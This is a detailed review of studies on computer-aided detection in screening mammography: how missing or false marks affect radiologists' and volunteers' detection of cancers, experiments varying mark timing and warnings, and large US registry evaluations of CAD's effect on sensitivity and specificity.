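Picking the best performers also creates a statistical problem. The readers who score highest on a test probably had some luck as well as skill, and the luck is unlikely to repeat. If the researchers had chosen the six best readers from one unaided session and then tested them in another, the group would probably have done worse the second time. This effect, called regression to the mean, would look exactly like harm from the software here, because the researchers used the unaided readings both to choose the six and as the baseline for judging them.

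Povyakalo and colleagues thought this was unlikely to have had much influence. They point out that readers' ability was not significantly correlated with their sensitivity (p = 0.08), so choosing readers for high ability would not necessarily mean choosing those who had been lucky with the cancers. But a p-value of 0.08 in a sample of 50 is poor evidence of no correlation, and the six did recall more cancers without the software than the other readers did, especially among the harder cancers.

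In the published figures, the six readers had an unaided sensitivity of 40% on the harder cancers, compared with 31% for all 50 readers. If their whole lead was luck, their sensitivity should have fallen by about 10 points, to about 31%, in another session without the software. The measured fall was 14.5 points. Regression to the mean could therefore account for roughly two-thirds of the apparent harm at most, which would leave only about four decisions to explain. Readers differ in skill, so regression's true share is probably smaller.

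There are other reasons to think the software might do most harm to good readers. A missing mark cannot make a reader overlook a faint tumour that they would never have found anyway. In their handbook chapter, Alberdi and colleagues cite a study of spelling and grammar checkers by Galletta and colleagues, in which errors that the software missed did more harm to people with strong verbal skills than to people with weaker ones. But the other 44 readers also had many correct recalls to lose. Without the software, they recalled the harder cancers 193 times, more than five times the total for the six best readers. If missing or misplaced marks were generally harmful, some of the harm should have appeared among these 44 readers.

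Even if the software did hinder the six best readers, the 2013 analysis does not show that missing marks were the reason. It is natural to suspect them, because the software had missed 11 of the 15 harder cancers. But when Povyakalo and colleagues analysed the cancers it had marked correctly separately from those it had not, the average effect was not statistically significant in either group. They did find a significant fall of 0.12 for the six best readers on the 20 interval cancers, of which the software had missed 11 and correctly marked 9.

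An earlier analysis suggests that missing marks may not explain the loss among the most able readers. In 2008, Alberdi and colleagues ran a similar regression on individual areas of the mammogram, averaging each reader's ability over both sessions to reduce the problem of lucky readers. The regression covered only cancerous areas that the software had marked correctly, yet they again estimated a significant loss among the most able 10% to 20% of readers, on areas that about half of all readers had misjudged. They suggest that marks may distract very good readers. Another suggestion is that readers see so many false marks that they come to treat a mark on a doubtful area as a reason to be less suspicious.

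### What readers did with individual lesions

That regression was part of a larger study of how readers had dealt with individual lesions. The trial counted a decision to recall a woman with cancer as correct even if the reader had missed the tumour and recalled her because of a harmless shadow in the other breast. The researchers therefore used the readers' paper forms to see what each reader had responded to.

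The researchers had usable forms for 59 of the 60 cancers. Their handbook chapter gives the total as 5,839 forms, close to the 5,900 that 50 readers would produce by reading 59 cases twice. The 2008 article gives 2,889, which is closer to the number of pairs of readings. For each cancer, they traced the software's marks and an expert radiologist's outline of the tumour onto a transparent sheet. They laid the sheet over each form and recorded which areas the reader had marked and how suspicious the reader thought each one was.

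The detailed analysis left out 14 cancers that all 50 readers had recalled both times. In the other 45 cancers, the expert identified 82 cancerous areas. The software correctly marked 48 of them, gave one the wrong type of mark and left 33 unmarked.

With the software, readers noted the correctly marked areas 1.6 percentage points more often and graded them as suspicious 2.0 points more often. They noted the remaining areas 4.7 points less often and graded them as suspicious 3.7 points less often. Both falls were statistically significant, with 95% confidence limits of no less than 1.9 and 1.2 points. Over all 82 areas, the changes were small and not significant, as were the changes in recall decisions across the whole trial.

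This is more direct evidence of harm than the 2013 analysis because it uses all 50 readers and does not depend on a dividing line chosen afterwards. However, it concerns areas rather than women. A cancer may appear in more than one place, and the software can miss one area but correctly mark the same cancer elsewhere on the mammogram. A reader who recalls the woman because of the correct mark has little reason to record the second area, and the omission does the woman no harm. For these 45 cancers, readers recalled the woman in 1,438 of 2,142 readings without the software and 1,450 of 2,142 with it, so the lost areas did not lead to fewer recalls overall.

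The forms don't show whether readers overlooked the unmarked areas or saw and dismissed them, but the results for marked areas show that the software affected judgement. Correct marks raised the share of areas graded as suspicious slightly more than the share noted at all, which suggests that readers also became more suspicious of some areas they would have noted anyway. False marks had a larger effect. Readers were 12.3 percentage points more likely to note a harmless area if the software had marked it, and 4.9 points more likely to think it suspicious. Alberdi and colleagues take this as a sign that readers used the marks to help decide what a lesion was, as well as to find it. Readers who use marks this way may well also take the lack of a mark as a sign that an area is healthy.

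The forms also show that in about 13.5% of the recalls, the reader was right by luck, having not identified the cancer as the suspicious area. There were 196 of these lucky recalls without the software and 196 with it, though only 78 involved the same reader and the same cancer both times. On these figures, the software did not increase lucky recalls overall, even though its false marks might have given readers another reason to recall women whose cancers it had marked wrongly. The researchers warn that other reasonable rules for deciding whether a reader has identified a cancer could give a figure higher or lower than 13.5%.

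These results give little support to the explanation that readers adopted a stricter standard for recall. A stricter standard should have reduced both the lucky recalls, which often rest on doubtful shadows, and the recalls of healthy women, but neither total changed much. The evidence from this trial favours the explanations in which readers respond to the presence or absence of particular marks, either looking less carefully where there is no mark or taking its absence as reassurance.

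### When reader and software miss the same cancer

A missing mark does no harm if the reader finds the cancer anyway. The most important measure for patients is how often the reader and the software both miss a cancer, which can happen frequently even if the software doesn't influence the reader.

Alberdi and colleagues approached this with a model from reliability engineering, where designers sometimes run two different programs on the same task in the hope that they will not fail together. The model gives each cancer two difficulties. One is the chance that a randomly chosen reader misses it without the software, and the other is the chance that the software does not mark it correctly. If the reader doesn't see the output, one can treat the two failures on any single cancer as independent and multiply their probabilities. Averaging the result over all cancers gives:

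P(both miss) = P(reader misses) × P(software misses) + covariance of the two difficulties

The covariance measures whether the two difficulties rise and fall together. To calculate it, we subtract the average difficulty for readers from each cancer's difficulty for readers, do the same for the software, multiply the two differences, and average the products over all the cancers. If the cancers hard for readers are also hard for the software, the covariance is positive, and the two miss the same cancer more often than we would expect from their separate error rates. If the software did best on the cancers readers find hardest, the covariance would be negative.

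Povyakalo and colleagues published the figures needed for a worked example. The percentages below combine their two groups of readers, all reading without the software. The last column shows the product of the two miss rates within each group of cancers, easier and harder, averaged over all 60 cancers.

| Cancers | Number | Readers miss | Software misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 45 | 9.9% | 17.8% | 1.8% |
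| Harder | 15 | 69.4% | 73.3% | 50.9% |
| All | 60 | 24.7% | 31.7% | 14.0% |

If the errors of readers and software were unrelated, both would miss the cancer in 24.7% × 31.7% = 7.8% of readings. The rate in the table is 14.0%, so the covariance adds 6.2 percentage points, nearly doubling the rate of joint misses. Almost all of these misses involve the 15 harder cancers.

The 2013 paper's figures used here imply that the software correctly marked 41 of the 60 cancers, but another of its tables gives 45. The correlation does not depend on which is right. The decision counts that Alberdi and colleagues published in 2005 fit the figure of 45. In 427 decisions made without the software's help, readers missed a cancer that the software also missed. That is 14.3% of all their decisions on cancers. If 45 cancers were correctly marked and the errors were independent, the share would be only 6.2%.

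The interval cancers suggest that the overlap is not limited to the trial's 50 readers. Other people had missed these 20 cancers in ordinary screening before the trial, and the software correctly marked only 45% of them, compared with 90% of the cancers that screening had found. People and the software evidently miss cancers with the same faint or ambiguous appearances. The organisers deliberately included a range of easy and difficult cases, which may exaggerate the contrast, but the contrast does not depend on how the trial's readers performed.

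Seeing the software's output may also add to joint misses by changing the reader's own chance of missing the cancer. In the trial, joint misses rose from 427 without the software to 445 with it, or from 14.3% of decisions to 14.9%. So on these cancers, the software's influence accounts for roughly half a percentage point, and the difficulty that readers and software share accounts for six to eight points. Readers would have missed most of the jointly missed cancers even without the software. The proportions could be different for cancers with no mark at all, which were very rare in this trial.

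Shared difficulty also affects how engineers should improve the software. Suppose they can change it to correctly mark eight more of the 60 cancers. If the eight are the easier ones it had been missing, joint misses fall from 14.0% to 12.7%. If they are eight of the harder ones, joint misses fall to 4.8%. Both versions have the same sensitivity, so a laboratory test of the program alone would rate them equally.

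For this reason, Alberdi and colleagues recommend making the software more sensitive to the kinds of cancer that readers tend to overlook, even if its average performance does not improve. It could then be less sensitive to the kinds that readers rarely miss, which would reduce false marks. They also raise the possibility of adjusting the program to each reader's weaknesses. A program trained to imitate expert readers may instead be most reliable on the cancers that experts need the least help finding. Similarly, when a person and an AI program read independently, the program adds little if it misses the same cancers as the person.

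## Experiments that changed the marks, the warnings and the order of reading

The British researchers could use only the marks ImageChecker produced, and it tended to miss the cancers that readers also found hardest. Other researchers have controlled the marks, so that the same lesion is marked in one reading and unmarked in another. Psychologists have also varied when the marks appear and what they tell people about them beforehand, to test whether using the software differently would stop people missing what it leaves unmarked.

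### The same images with and without marks

Poller, Zheng and colleagues chose 120 mammograms that showed 57 masses and 38 clusters of calcifications, and displayed them in five ways. One display had no marks, and the other four combined a sensitivity of 90% or 50% with either 0.5 or 2 false marks per image. About 10 of the 95 lesions have no mark at 90% sensitivity, and about 48 have none at 50%. At least 38 lesions must therefore be marked at one sensitivity and unmarked at the other, so researchers can compare how readers judge the same lesion with and without its mark. The share of marks that fall on a real lesion also varies, from about six in ten at the best setting to about one in six at the worst (calculated from the figures above).

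Zheng, Swensson and colleagues (2004), in *Detection and classification performance levels of mammographic masses under different computer-aided detection*, varied the marks shown to eight radiologists, who detected fewer of the abnormalities in unmarked areas. This result alone does not show that missing marks did harm, because the radiologists had the software's help with the marked lesions. Showing harm requires a comparison with unaided reading.

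In 2006, Taplin and colleagues compared mammogram readings with and without computer-aided detection (CAD). According to Patient Care Online's *For Mammogram's Meaning, Radiologists Reign Over Computer*, they selected 341 mammograms from more than 56,000 American screening mammograms taken between 1996 and 1998. Of the women selected, 114 had developed breast cancer within a year of the mammogram, 113 had developed it between 13 months and two years after, and 114 had stayed free of cancer for two years. Nineteen radiologists read the mammograms both ways, in sessions six months apart.

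Overall, the software made no difference to sensitivity. The radiologists identified 63.2% of the cancers that appeared within a year when they read unaided and 62% when they used CAD. For visible lesions that the software had marked, sensitivity was 82.7% unaided and 83.1% with CAD. But for visible lesions it had left unmarked, sensitivity fell from 37.4% to 30.1%, so the radiologists found about four of these cancers with CAD for every five they found alone. The contrast between marked and unmarked lesions was statistically significant, and the cancers that appeared in the second year followed a similar pattern.

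The loss of 7.3 points is about three times the 2.3 points in the British trial for cancers the software had missed, and less than a third of the 25 points in the 2004 experiment. The 7.3-point figure deserves more weight than the 2004 one because the same radiologists read the same mammograms both times. It also covers a broader group of cancers. Taplin and colleagues counted a cancer as unmarked if its own lesion had no mark, so the software may have marked something else on some of these mammograms.

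Patient Care Online quotes Taplin as saying that radiologists "may have been deferring" to the software. Being stricter about recall whenever they used CAD would explain why they became slightly better at recognising women without cancer. But it should also have made them miss some marked cancers, unless the correct marks made up for that loss almost exactly. The gain on marked cancers was only 0.4 points, which offset very little of the harm.

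### Why psychologists use volunteers

Realistic experiments take a lot of time because most of the images should be normal, and trained readers have little time for experiments. The rarity of cancers affects how people search. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) cites a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people looked for a target on a screen. They missed 7% of the targets when half the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

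Wolfe and Van Wert later proposed that when targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and want more evidence before they say a target is there. Reduced search and a stricter standard are two of the three explanations for missed unmarked cancers. Screening therefore already pushes readers towards the errors that a missing mark might encourage.

Kunar recruited students at the University of Warwick who had never read a mammogram and showed them real, normal mammograms. On a tenth of these, Kunar had inserted one of four cancers, cut from other mammograms, at a random place in the breast. A red square served as the software's mark. Of every 100 inserted cancers, 60 were inside the square, 20 had the square somewhere else, and 20 had no square. A quarter of the mammograms without a cancer also had a square. The students pressed one key if they thought a cancer was present and another if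 they did not.

Kunar placed the squares instead of using a detection program, so the unmarked targets should have been no fainter on average than the marked ones. This avoids a problem that complicates every study of real software, where the cancers the program misses may also be harder for readers to see.

An earlier experiment of this kind, by Kunar and colleagues in 2017, included a condition without any marks. Compared with that condition, volunteers found more targets when the square was in the right place, and missed far more when it was in the wrong place or absent. Kunar also cites an eye-tracking study by Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) as evidence that people rely too much on marks shown together with the image. One suggested reason is that a bright mark draws the eye before the person has formed a view of the image. That could explain why volunteers miss a target when the square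 is elsewhere, but not why they miss one on a display with no square. In that case, they must be responding to the square's absence or have learned to search less because a square usually marks the target.

### Marks at once, on request or after a first search

If marks do harm because they appear too early, showing them later should help. Kunar compared three arrangements in two experiments, with 20 students in each and 1,000 displays per arrangement.

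In the first experiment, the students either saw the marks at once or gave an answer and then chose whether to check it against the marks. They chose to check on only 34% of displays, and not significantly more often when a target was present. They missed 32% of targets with marks on request, compared with 26% when the marks appeared at once. But their false alarm rate, the share of displays without a target on which they reported one, was lower with marks on request, at 17% compared with 30%. Most of the extra misses were on correctly marked targets, and the students had often not asked to see those marks. Misses on unmarked targets did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

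Many of these students were not trying very hard. Kunar excluded one of them and about 14% of the others' responses, nearly all because the students pressed a key within a fifth of a second, too quickly to have searched a mammogram.

In the second experiment, Kunar encouraged the students to search thoroughly and always showed them the marks after their first answer, which they could then change. Compared with showing the marks immediately, this lowered misses from 29% to 21% without a significant change in false alarms. Kunar concludes that clinics should show marks after a first read by default.

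The improvement came from the wrongly marked targets. On unmarked targets, the difference between the two arrangements was not significant (p = 0.14). On correctly marked targets, misses rose from 6% to 11%, perhaps because students were reluctant to change answers they had already given.

The students also probably did not find the wrongly marked targets. Their first look lasted 1.25 seconds on average and their second only about half a second, so they are unlikely to have searched again. Kunar thinks it more likely that they took the square as a sign that they had missed something and changed their answer to "present". This counted as a success because they did not have to say where the cancer was. In a clinic, the same guess would lead to a correct recall only by luck. If so, the students should also have raised more false alarms on normal displays with a square, but they did not, a pattern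 Kunar calls puzzling.

The trade-off also depends on how good the software is. In this experiment, a 5-point rise in misses on the 60 correctly marked targets meant 3 extra misses, so delaying the marks reduced total misses if it prevented more than 3 among the other 40. With software that correctly marks 90 cancers in 100, the same rise would, by simple arithmetic, mean 4.5 extra misses, and delay would have to prevent misses on nearly half of the remaining 10 cancers to offset them. Real readers may not show a 5-point rise, but better software leaves less to gain from protecting people against its wrong marks.

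Du-Crow and colleagues raised a different objection in 2019, suggesting that readers who know marks are coming treat them as a safety net and search less carefully the first time. According to Kunar, their eye-tracking study found that people searching before they saw CAD marks covered less of the image than people who would get no CAD. If they are right, reading the image before seeing the marks does not fully prevent readers from missing unmarked cancers.

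Kunar argues that the second experiment counts against the objection, because people did best when the marks came later. But the experiment compared late marks only with early ones, not with no marks. People could do better with late marks than with early ones and still search less than they would with no marks, so the safety-net effect is still possible.

Another experiment suggests that the order of reading may matter less than the quality of the software. Seven readers looked for simulated masses on two sets of 100 mammogram images. They read first without marks, then with marks shown either after a first read or during reading. The table gives the share of masses they found.

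| | Software alone | Readers alone | Marks after a first read | Marks during reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint masses | 73.5% | 42.2% | 54.0% | 59.4% |
| Clearer masses | 70.9% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 79.7% |

The software helped much more with the faint masses, which it found far more often than the readers did. On a measure that combined detections and false positives, the two orders of reading did not differ significantly for either set. Even when they could see the marks, the readers found fewer of the faint masses than the software had marked, so they must have dismissed many correct marks, as the British readers did. However, the figures combine marked and unmarked masses, so a gain on the marked ones could hide a loss on the unmarked ones.

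### Telling people that the software can fail

Manufacturers have mostly relied on warnings. Researchers at Warwick tested warnings in three later experiments, each with the same kind of display and 40 new volunteers. Half the volunteers in each experiment read a message about the benefits of the marks, and half read a warning about their drawbacks. All of them saw the marks as soon as the display appeared.

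The mild warning was that the marks were likely to make people miss a cancer if they used them incorrectly. It had no measurable effect on misses or false alarms. In the next experiment, where half the displays contained a target, the researchers gave a stronger warning. They told volunteers that people rely on the marks and fail to search properly, that the marks are often wrong, and that volunteers should ignore the marks. Volunteers given this warning missed fewer of the wrongly marked targets than those who had read about the benefits of the marks, and raised fewer false alarms where there was a false mark. They did not miss more of the correctly marked targets. The evidence for both improvements was weak, with p-values of 0.04 and 0.03.

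The third experiment repeated the strong warning with targets on only a tenth of the displays. The warning again reduced false alarms, with stronger evidence than before (p = 0.005), but it no longer reduced misses. The researchers concluded that the warning was not enough to overcome people's tendency to miss rare targets. Cancers are far rarer in real screening than targets were in this experiment.

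Warnings did not significantly change how many unmarked targets the volunteers missed in any of the three experiments. This may be because distrust of the marks is easier to act on when a square appears, since the volunteer can look elsewhere or decline to report what is inside it. When no square appears, the volunteer has to remember that an ordinary-looking image might be one of the software's failures. The warning on ImageChecker's label did refer to missing marks, which may make it more useful in principle. But it was milder than an order to ignore the software, and the marks still influenced volunteers who were given that order.

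### What volunteers can show about trained readers

Psychologists who run these experiments assume that experts and beginners search images using the same basic visual processes. If they do, experiments with volunteers can show whether a missing mark is enough to make people miss a target they would otherwise have found, and the 2017 comparison with no marks is good evidence that it is. The experiments can also show which changes are promising enough to try with radiologists.

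The student experiments are a poor guide to the size of the effect. The students spent a second or two on each image, while the radiologists in one of the reader studies described below took more than a minute per case. The students had learned to recognise only four cancers, which they saw repeatedly, and nobody's health depended on their answers. Kunar suggests that experienced radiologists may be better at disregarding false marks and at recognising a cancer when the software fails, in which case the marks would mislead new readers most. But Taplin's radiologists were trained, and they still missed a fifth of the unmarked cancers they could find without the software.

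The targets also differ from real missed cancers because Kunar chose places where the cancer was clearly distinguishable once a person looked straight at it. A student who missed one had probably not looked at it, or not for long enough, but a radiologist may look at a faint tumour for some time and decide it is normal tissue. Volunteer experiments are therefore good evidence of how marks affect search and much weaker evidence about false reassurance.

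### Software that responds only to a query

*Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support*, which reports a Dutch screening experiment, argues that readers overlook few lesions but misjudge many, so software should help them interpret lesions. The researchers built a workstation that shows no marks until a reader clicks on a suspicious spot. If the program has detected something there, it outlines the area in a colour between yellow and red and displays a score for how likely the area is to be malignant. The reader cannot display all the marks at once.

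With this design, a mammogram on which the program has detected nothing looks the same as one on which it has detected ten suspicious areas, so a lack of marks cannot lead a reader to stop searching early. Readers also see few of the obvious false marks, because they don't click on areas that are plainly normal. However, the software can no longer point out a cancer that the reader has overlooked.

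The researchers tested the workstation on 120 cases from the Dutch screening programme. In 40, the original readers had missed a malignant mass that was visible in hindsight, and the other 80 had no cancer. Four screening radiologists and five non-radiologists with some skill in reading mammograms read every case with and without the software, in separate sessions, and scored each finding from 0 to 100.

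The researchers used the scores to rule out a change in strictness. They varied the score at which a finding would count as a recall and measured the share of cancers the reader had located correctly at each setting. They then averaged this share over the settings at which the reader would have recalled no more than 10% of the normal cases. A reader who gave lower scores to everything when using the software would therefore get the same result as before.

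On this measure, average performance rose from 25.1% without the software to 34.8% with it (p = 0.012). Reading time hardly changed, going from 84.7 to 85.9 seconds per case. The non-radiologists, who do not read screening mammograms for a living, improved from 25.2% to 39.2% and accounted for about four-fifths of the total gain (calculated from the individual results). The radiologists improved less, from 24.9% to 29.3%, and one of the four got worse.

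On average, readers did not query only 5 of the program's 41 correct detections, so they had at least looked at most of these tumours. This supports the researchers' view that misjudgement was the main problem. But the readers knew roughly how many cases contained cancer and had instructions to report at least one finding unless a case was obviously normal. Under those conditions, people will examine areas they would pass over in ordinary screening.

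Cancers can still go unmarked with this design. The program had failed to detect 7 of the 40 cancers, and a reader who clicked on one of those would have got no response. The lesion would have been one the reader had doubts about, and a missing mark deserves the least weight in such cases. The workstation protects readers against searching less thoroughly, but it may make them more likely to be falsely reassured. The researchers did not report the readers' results on these seven cancers separately.

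In one test, a formula rather than the reader decided how much the software should count. The formula took a weighted average of the reader's unaided score and the program's score, counting the program's score as zero where it had detected nothing. It therefore lowered the score of every unmarked finding by a fixed proportion. For the radiologists, the formula gave 32.7%, better than the 29.3% they achieved by using the software themselves, and it did better than three of the four individually. With so few readers, the difference may be due to chance, but it fits the view that people have trouble giving a missing mark the right weight.

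The study compared queries only with unaided reading. Kunar cites a later experiment by Hupse and colleagues (2013) that compared queries with ordinary marks and found queries more effective for detecting masses. That experiment too used a test set with many cancers and showed readers some mammograms more than once. Drew, Guthrie and Reback (2020) had volunteers search for a letter T among Ls and found that incorrect marks did less harm when people had to click on a location to see them. Kunar's own volunteers did badly with marks on request, but they chose whether to see all the marks on the image after they had answered, and mostly chose not to. Drew and colleagues awarded points for good performance, which gave their volunteers a reason to use the software.

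### Fewer misses, and their price

Querying offered the best balance of benefit and burden. It improved detection without increasing false alarms, and it added just under 3 seconds per case for the radiologists, or a little over two minutes in a sitting of 50. Delaying the marks reduced volunteers' misses with no significant rise in false alarms. However, the second look added about 40% to the time they had spent on the first, and they missed more of the correctly marked targets. Showing marks on request reduced false alarms but increased misses. Strong warnings added almost no burden, but they reliably reduced only false alarms.

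None of these changes has clearly reduced misses of unmarked cancers. Delays and warnings mainly helped people dismiss misplaced marks. When a mammogram has no marks, the more promising remedies are software that leaves fewer cancers unmarked and a reader who has not seen the software's output.

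## Computer-aided detection in American practice

While researchers were running these experiments, American radiologists began using CAD on millions of women. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that in 2001, three years after the FDA approved CAD, radiologists used it on fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, raised its payments for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. Lehman and colleagues put the national cost at more than $400 million a year.

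Everyday practice gives researchers far more cancers to study than any reader experiment, and radiologists found or missed those cancers under ordinary working conditions. But these American studies did not randomly assign which mammograms radiologists would read with CAD, and their results depended heavily on how researchers made the comparison.

### Counting the cancers that marks add

In an early favourable study, Freer and Ulissey (2001) followed 12,860 women at a community breast centre. The study used a sequential design, in which the radiologist recorded a decision without CAD, then looked at the marks and recorded another. According to *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, a review of imaging technology, the radiologists alone detected 41 of the study's 49 cancers and the software detected 40. The marks therefore added 8 cancers to the radiologists' 41, a gain of 19.5%. The recall rate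 rose from 6.5% to 7.7%, and radiologists dismissed 97.4% of the marks.

The software missed 9 of the 49 cancers, and the radiologists had found all 9 before they saw any marks. This result offers little reassurance because it could hardly have been different. The 49 include only cancers that the radiologists or the software detected, so a cancer that both missed would not be among them. A sequential study also cannot record a loss if radiologists follow the label and never withdraw a recall after seeing the marks.

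The first reading may also be a poor guide to how well the radiologist would do without CAD. Some of the eye-tracking evidence suggests that people may search less carefully when they know that marks are coming.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a radiologist without software finds 80 of 100 cancers. The same radiologist, when expecting the software to mark cancers, finds 74 at the first reading and 6 more after checking the marks. In a sequential study, CAD would appear to increase the number of cancers found by 8%, from 74 to 80. A comparison with the years before the clinic bought the software would show no change, because the radiologist found 80 then too.

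### Comparing a clinic with its own past

Before-and-after studies make that second comparison. Their results reflect any change in how radiologists search, but also everything else that changed in the meantime, such as the women's ages, the staff and the equipment. The number of cancers found also varies by chance. At four cancers per 1,000 women, a clinic that reads 10,000 mammograms a year would find an average of 40 cancers, but in about a third of years the total would be more than six above or below that. Six cancers is 15% of 40, not much smaller than the gain Freer and Ulissey reported.

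Studies disagreed on whether computer-aided detection (CAD) helps find more cancers. In 2004, Gur and colleagues found no significant change in recall or cancer detection with CAD, according to Yee's *Breast CAD specialists respond to JNCI study*. In *Computer-aided detection of breast cancer*, an editorial on that result, Elmore and Carney wrote that it is difficult to move from the enriched tests used for FDA approval to screening in actual practice. In contrast, Cupples and colleagues (2005), Gromet (2008), and Freer and Ulissey found significant increases in cancer detection, according to a handbook chapter by Alberdi and colleagues. Gromet reviewed 231,221 mammograms to compare CAD with double reading and reported that CAD improved sensitivity with only a small rise in recalls.

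Taylor and Potts (2008) combined ten studies of CAD in screening. According to Lehman and colleagues' summary of the review, CAD significantly increased recalls but did not significantly improve cancer detection. The pooled result is better evidence than any one clinic's experience, though pooling cannot remove a bias that the studies share. Levman (2013) later reviewed how the clinical studies had measured changes in sensitivity.

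A detection rate also leaves out the cancers that radiologists missed. To count those, researchers have to find out which women developed cancer after a negative screen.

### Three evaluations linked to cancer registries

The Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a network funded by the US government, links mammography records to cancer registries. Three large evaluations of computer-aided detection used its data. Fenton and colleagues published the first in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2007. *Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice*, by Fenton, Abraham and colleagues, followed in 2011, and Lehman and colleagues published the third in 2015.

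Each odds ratio in the table is the odds of a correct decision with CAD divided by the odds without it, adjusted for differences between the groups. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| | Fenton 2007 | Fenton 2011 | Lehman 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years and type of image | 1998–2002, film | 1998–2006, film | 2003–2009, digital |
| Women | 222,135 | 684,956 | 323,973 |
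| Mammograms | 429,345 | over 1.6 million | 625,625 |
| Facilities | 43, of which 7 adopted CAD | 90, of which 25 adopted CAD | 66 |
| Women with cancer, all / screened with CAD | 2,351 / 156 | 7,722 / 1,013 | 3,159 / 2,520 |
| Odds ratio for sensitivity | 1.46 (0.81–2.63) | 1.06 (0.84–1.33) | 0.81 (0.60–1.10) |
| Odds ratio for specificity | 0.68 (0.64–0.72) | 0.87 (0.85–0.89) | 1.02 (0.94–1.11) |

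In the 2007 study, all seven facilities that adopted CAD bought ImageChecker. Their specificity fell from 90.2% (90.0–90.4) before adoption to 87.2% (86.8–87.5) after, and biopsies rose by about a fifth. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% (76.3–84.0) to 84.0% (77.3–89.4), a difference that chance could easily explain. The facilities found 4.15 cancers per 1,000 mammograms before adoption (3.72–4.60) and 4.20 after (3.51–4.98). Fenton and colleagues calculated that CAD led to about 157 extra recalls and 15 extra biopsies for each additional cancer found.

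The 2011 study covered more than six times as many cancers screened with CAD, and the changes were smaller. According to NEJM Clinician, specificity at the facilities that adopted CAD fell from 91.9% to 91.4%, and the recall rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. MDedge's *CAD Software Does Not Improve Mammogram Accuracy* (2011) gives an odds ratio of 1.01 for finding a cancer. CAD also did not help find invasive cancers at an earlier stage or a smaller size.

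Lehman and colleagues compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it. Sensitivity was 85.3% (83.6–86.9) with CAD and 87.3% (84.5–89.7) without. Specificity was 91.6% (91.0–92.2) with CAD and 91.4% (90.6–92.0) without, so the extra recalls seen in earlier studies had disappeared. Radiologists found 4.06 cancers per 1,000 mammograms with CAD (3.8–4.4) and 4.10 without (3.6–4.6).

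The lower sensitivity with CAD could be due to chance or to differences between the women. About 73% of the mammograms read with CAD came a year after the previous one, compared with 58% of those read without it. Cancers have less time to grow between annual screens, so they are harder to see. In Fenton's 2007 data, sensitivity was 77% for women screened about a year earlier and 88% for those screened about two years earlier. Lehman and colleagues adjusted for this interval, along with age, race, year and registry. The adjustment barely changed the odds ratio, which went from 0.83 in the raw counts (calculated from the published figures) to 0.81.

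None of the three evaluations shows a clear gain in sensitivity. For this reason, Fenton (2015), in *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*, called on Congress to stop paying for the software. Lehman and colleagues also questioned continued payment. An insurer may reasonably stop paying for software that brings no benefit, whether or not it also causes readers to miss cancers.

### Radiologists who read both ways

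Comparing mammograms read with and without CAD also means comparing different radiologists. Lehman's data included 82 radiologists who always used CAD, 82 who never did, and 107 who used it for only some mammograms. These 107 read 337,572 mammograms with CAD and 45,990 without. Many worked at one site that had the software and another that did not. The researchers compared each radiologist's readings with CAD to the same person's readings without it, which removed lasting differences in skill.

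Sensitivity in this group was 83.3% (81.0–85.6) with CAD and 89.6% (86.0–93.1) without. The difference was statistically significant (odds ratio 0.53, confidence interval 0.29–0.97). Specificity was 90.7% (89.8–91.7) with CAD and 89.6% (88.6–91.1) without. The lower sensitivity with CAD is the most direct sign in the American data that it made radiologists miss cancers. The researchers said the result concerned them but advised caution in interpreting it because it came from a subgroup.

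The confidence interval is wide. With an unaided sensitivity of 89.6%, it corresponds to a loss of between about 0.3 and 18 percentage points. The paper does not give the number of cancers in the group, but if cancer was as common as in all of the study's unaided mammograms, the 45,990 mammograms contained about 226 cancers, or roughly two per radiologist. Unaided radiologists would have missed about 24 of these, and at the miss rate with CAD they would have missed about 38, so the apparent harm rests on about 14 additional missed cancers.

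Even when the same radiologists read with and without CAD, the mammograms in the two groups may differ. A clinic without CAD may have different patients or better access to earlier images. Lehman and colleagues also noted that radiologists may have preferred to use CAD on more difficult mammograms. The statistical model could adjust only for recorded differences.

Missing marks are also unlikely to explain the whole difference, because it is so large. Suppose the software failed to mark a quarter of the cancers correctly, as ImageChecker did in the British trial. For overall sensitivity to fall by 6.3 points, radiologists' sensitivity would have to fall by about 25 points on that quarter and not rise on the rest. The best estimate from the reader experiments, by Taplin and colleagues, was a loss of 7.3 points on visible lesions without a mark. A loss of that size on a quarter of cancers would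 lower overall sensitivity by only about 1.8 points. If missing marks contributed to the difference, something else probably did too, such as chance, harder cases or a general change in how radiologists read with CAD.

In another analysis, Lehman and colleagues modeled radiologists' ability to distinguish cancer from healthy tissue separately from their willingness to recall women. The analysis covered the 135 radiologists who had read at least one mammogram from a woman with cancer. Accuracy was significantly lower with CAD (p = 0.0023). Sensitivity was 84.9% (82.9–86.9) with CAD and 89.3% (86.9–91.7) without it, at nearly equal specificity. A stricter standard for recall would have raised specificity, so it cannot easily explain the lower sensitivity. However, this analysis again compared different radiologists. Its 4.4-point gap is also more than twice the 2-point gap from the researchers'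 main model, so the estimate evidently depends a good deal on the choice of model.

### What CAD's defenders objected to

The 2007 study caused an outcry among CAD's supporters. As Yee reports, they pointed out that only seven of the 43 facilities had used CAD, that these accounted for 7% of the mammograms, and that the radiologists who read mammograms with CAD were different from those who read without it. Facilities that buy new software early may well differ from those that don't.

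Fenton and colleagues had partly dealt with this by comparing the seven facilities with their own past, since their women and radiologists were similar before and after they adopted CAD. The researchers also considered whether these facilities had simply moved closer to the average. Before CAD, the seven recalled 10.1% of women, compared with 11.2% at the facilities that never adopted it. Afterwards they recalled 13.2%, well above the average. The 2011 study included 25 facilities that had adopted CAD and again found lower specificity, though the drop was much smaller.

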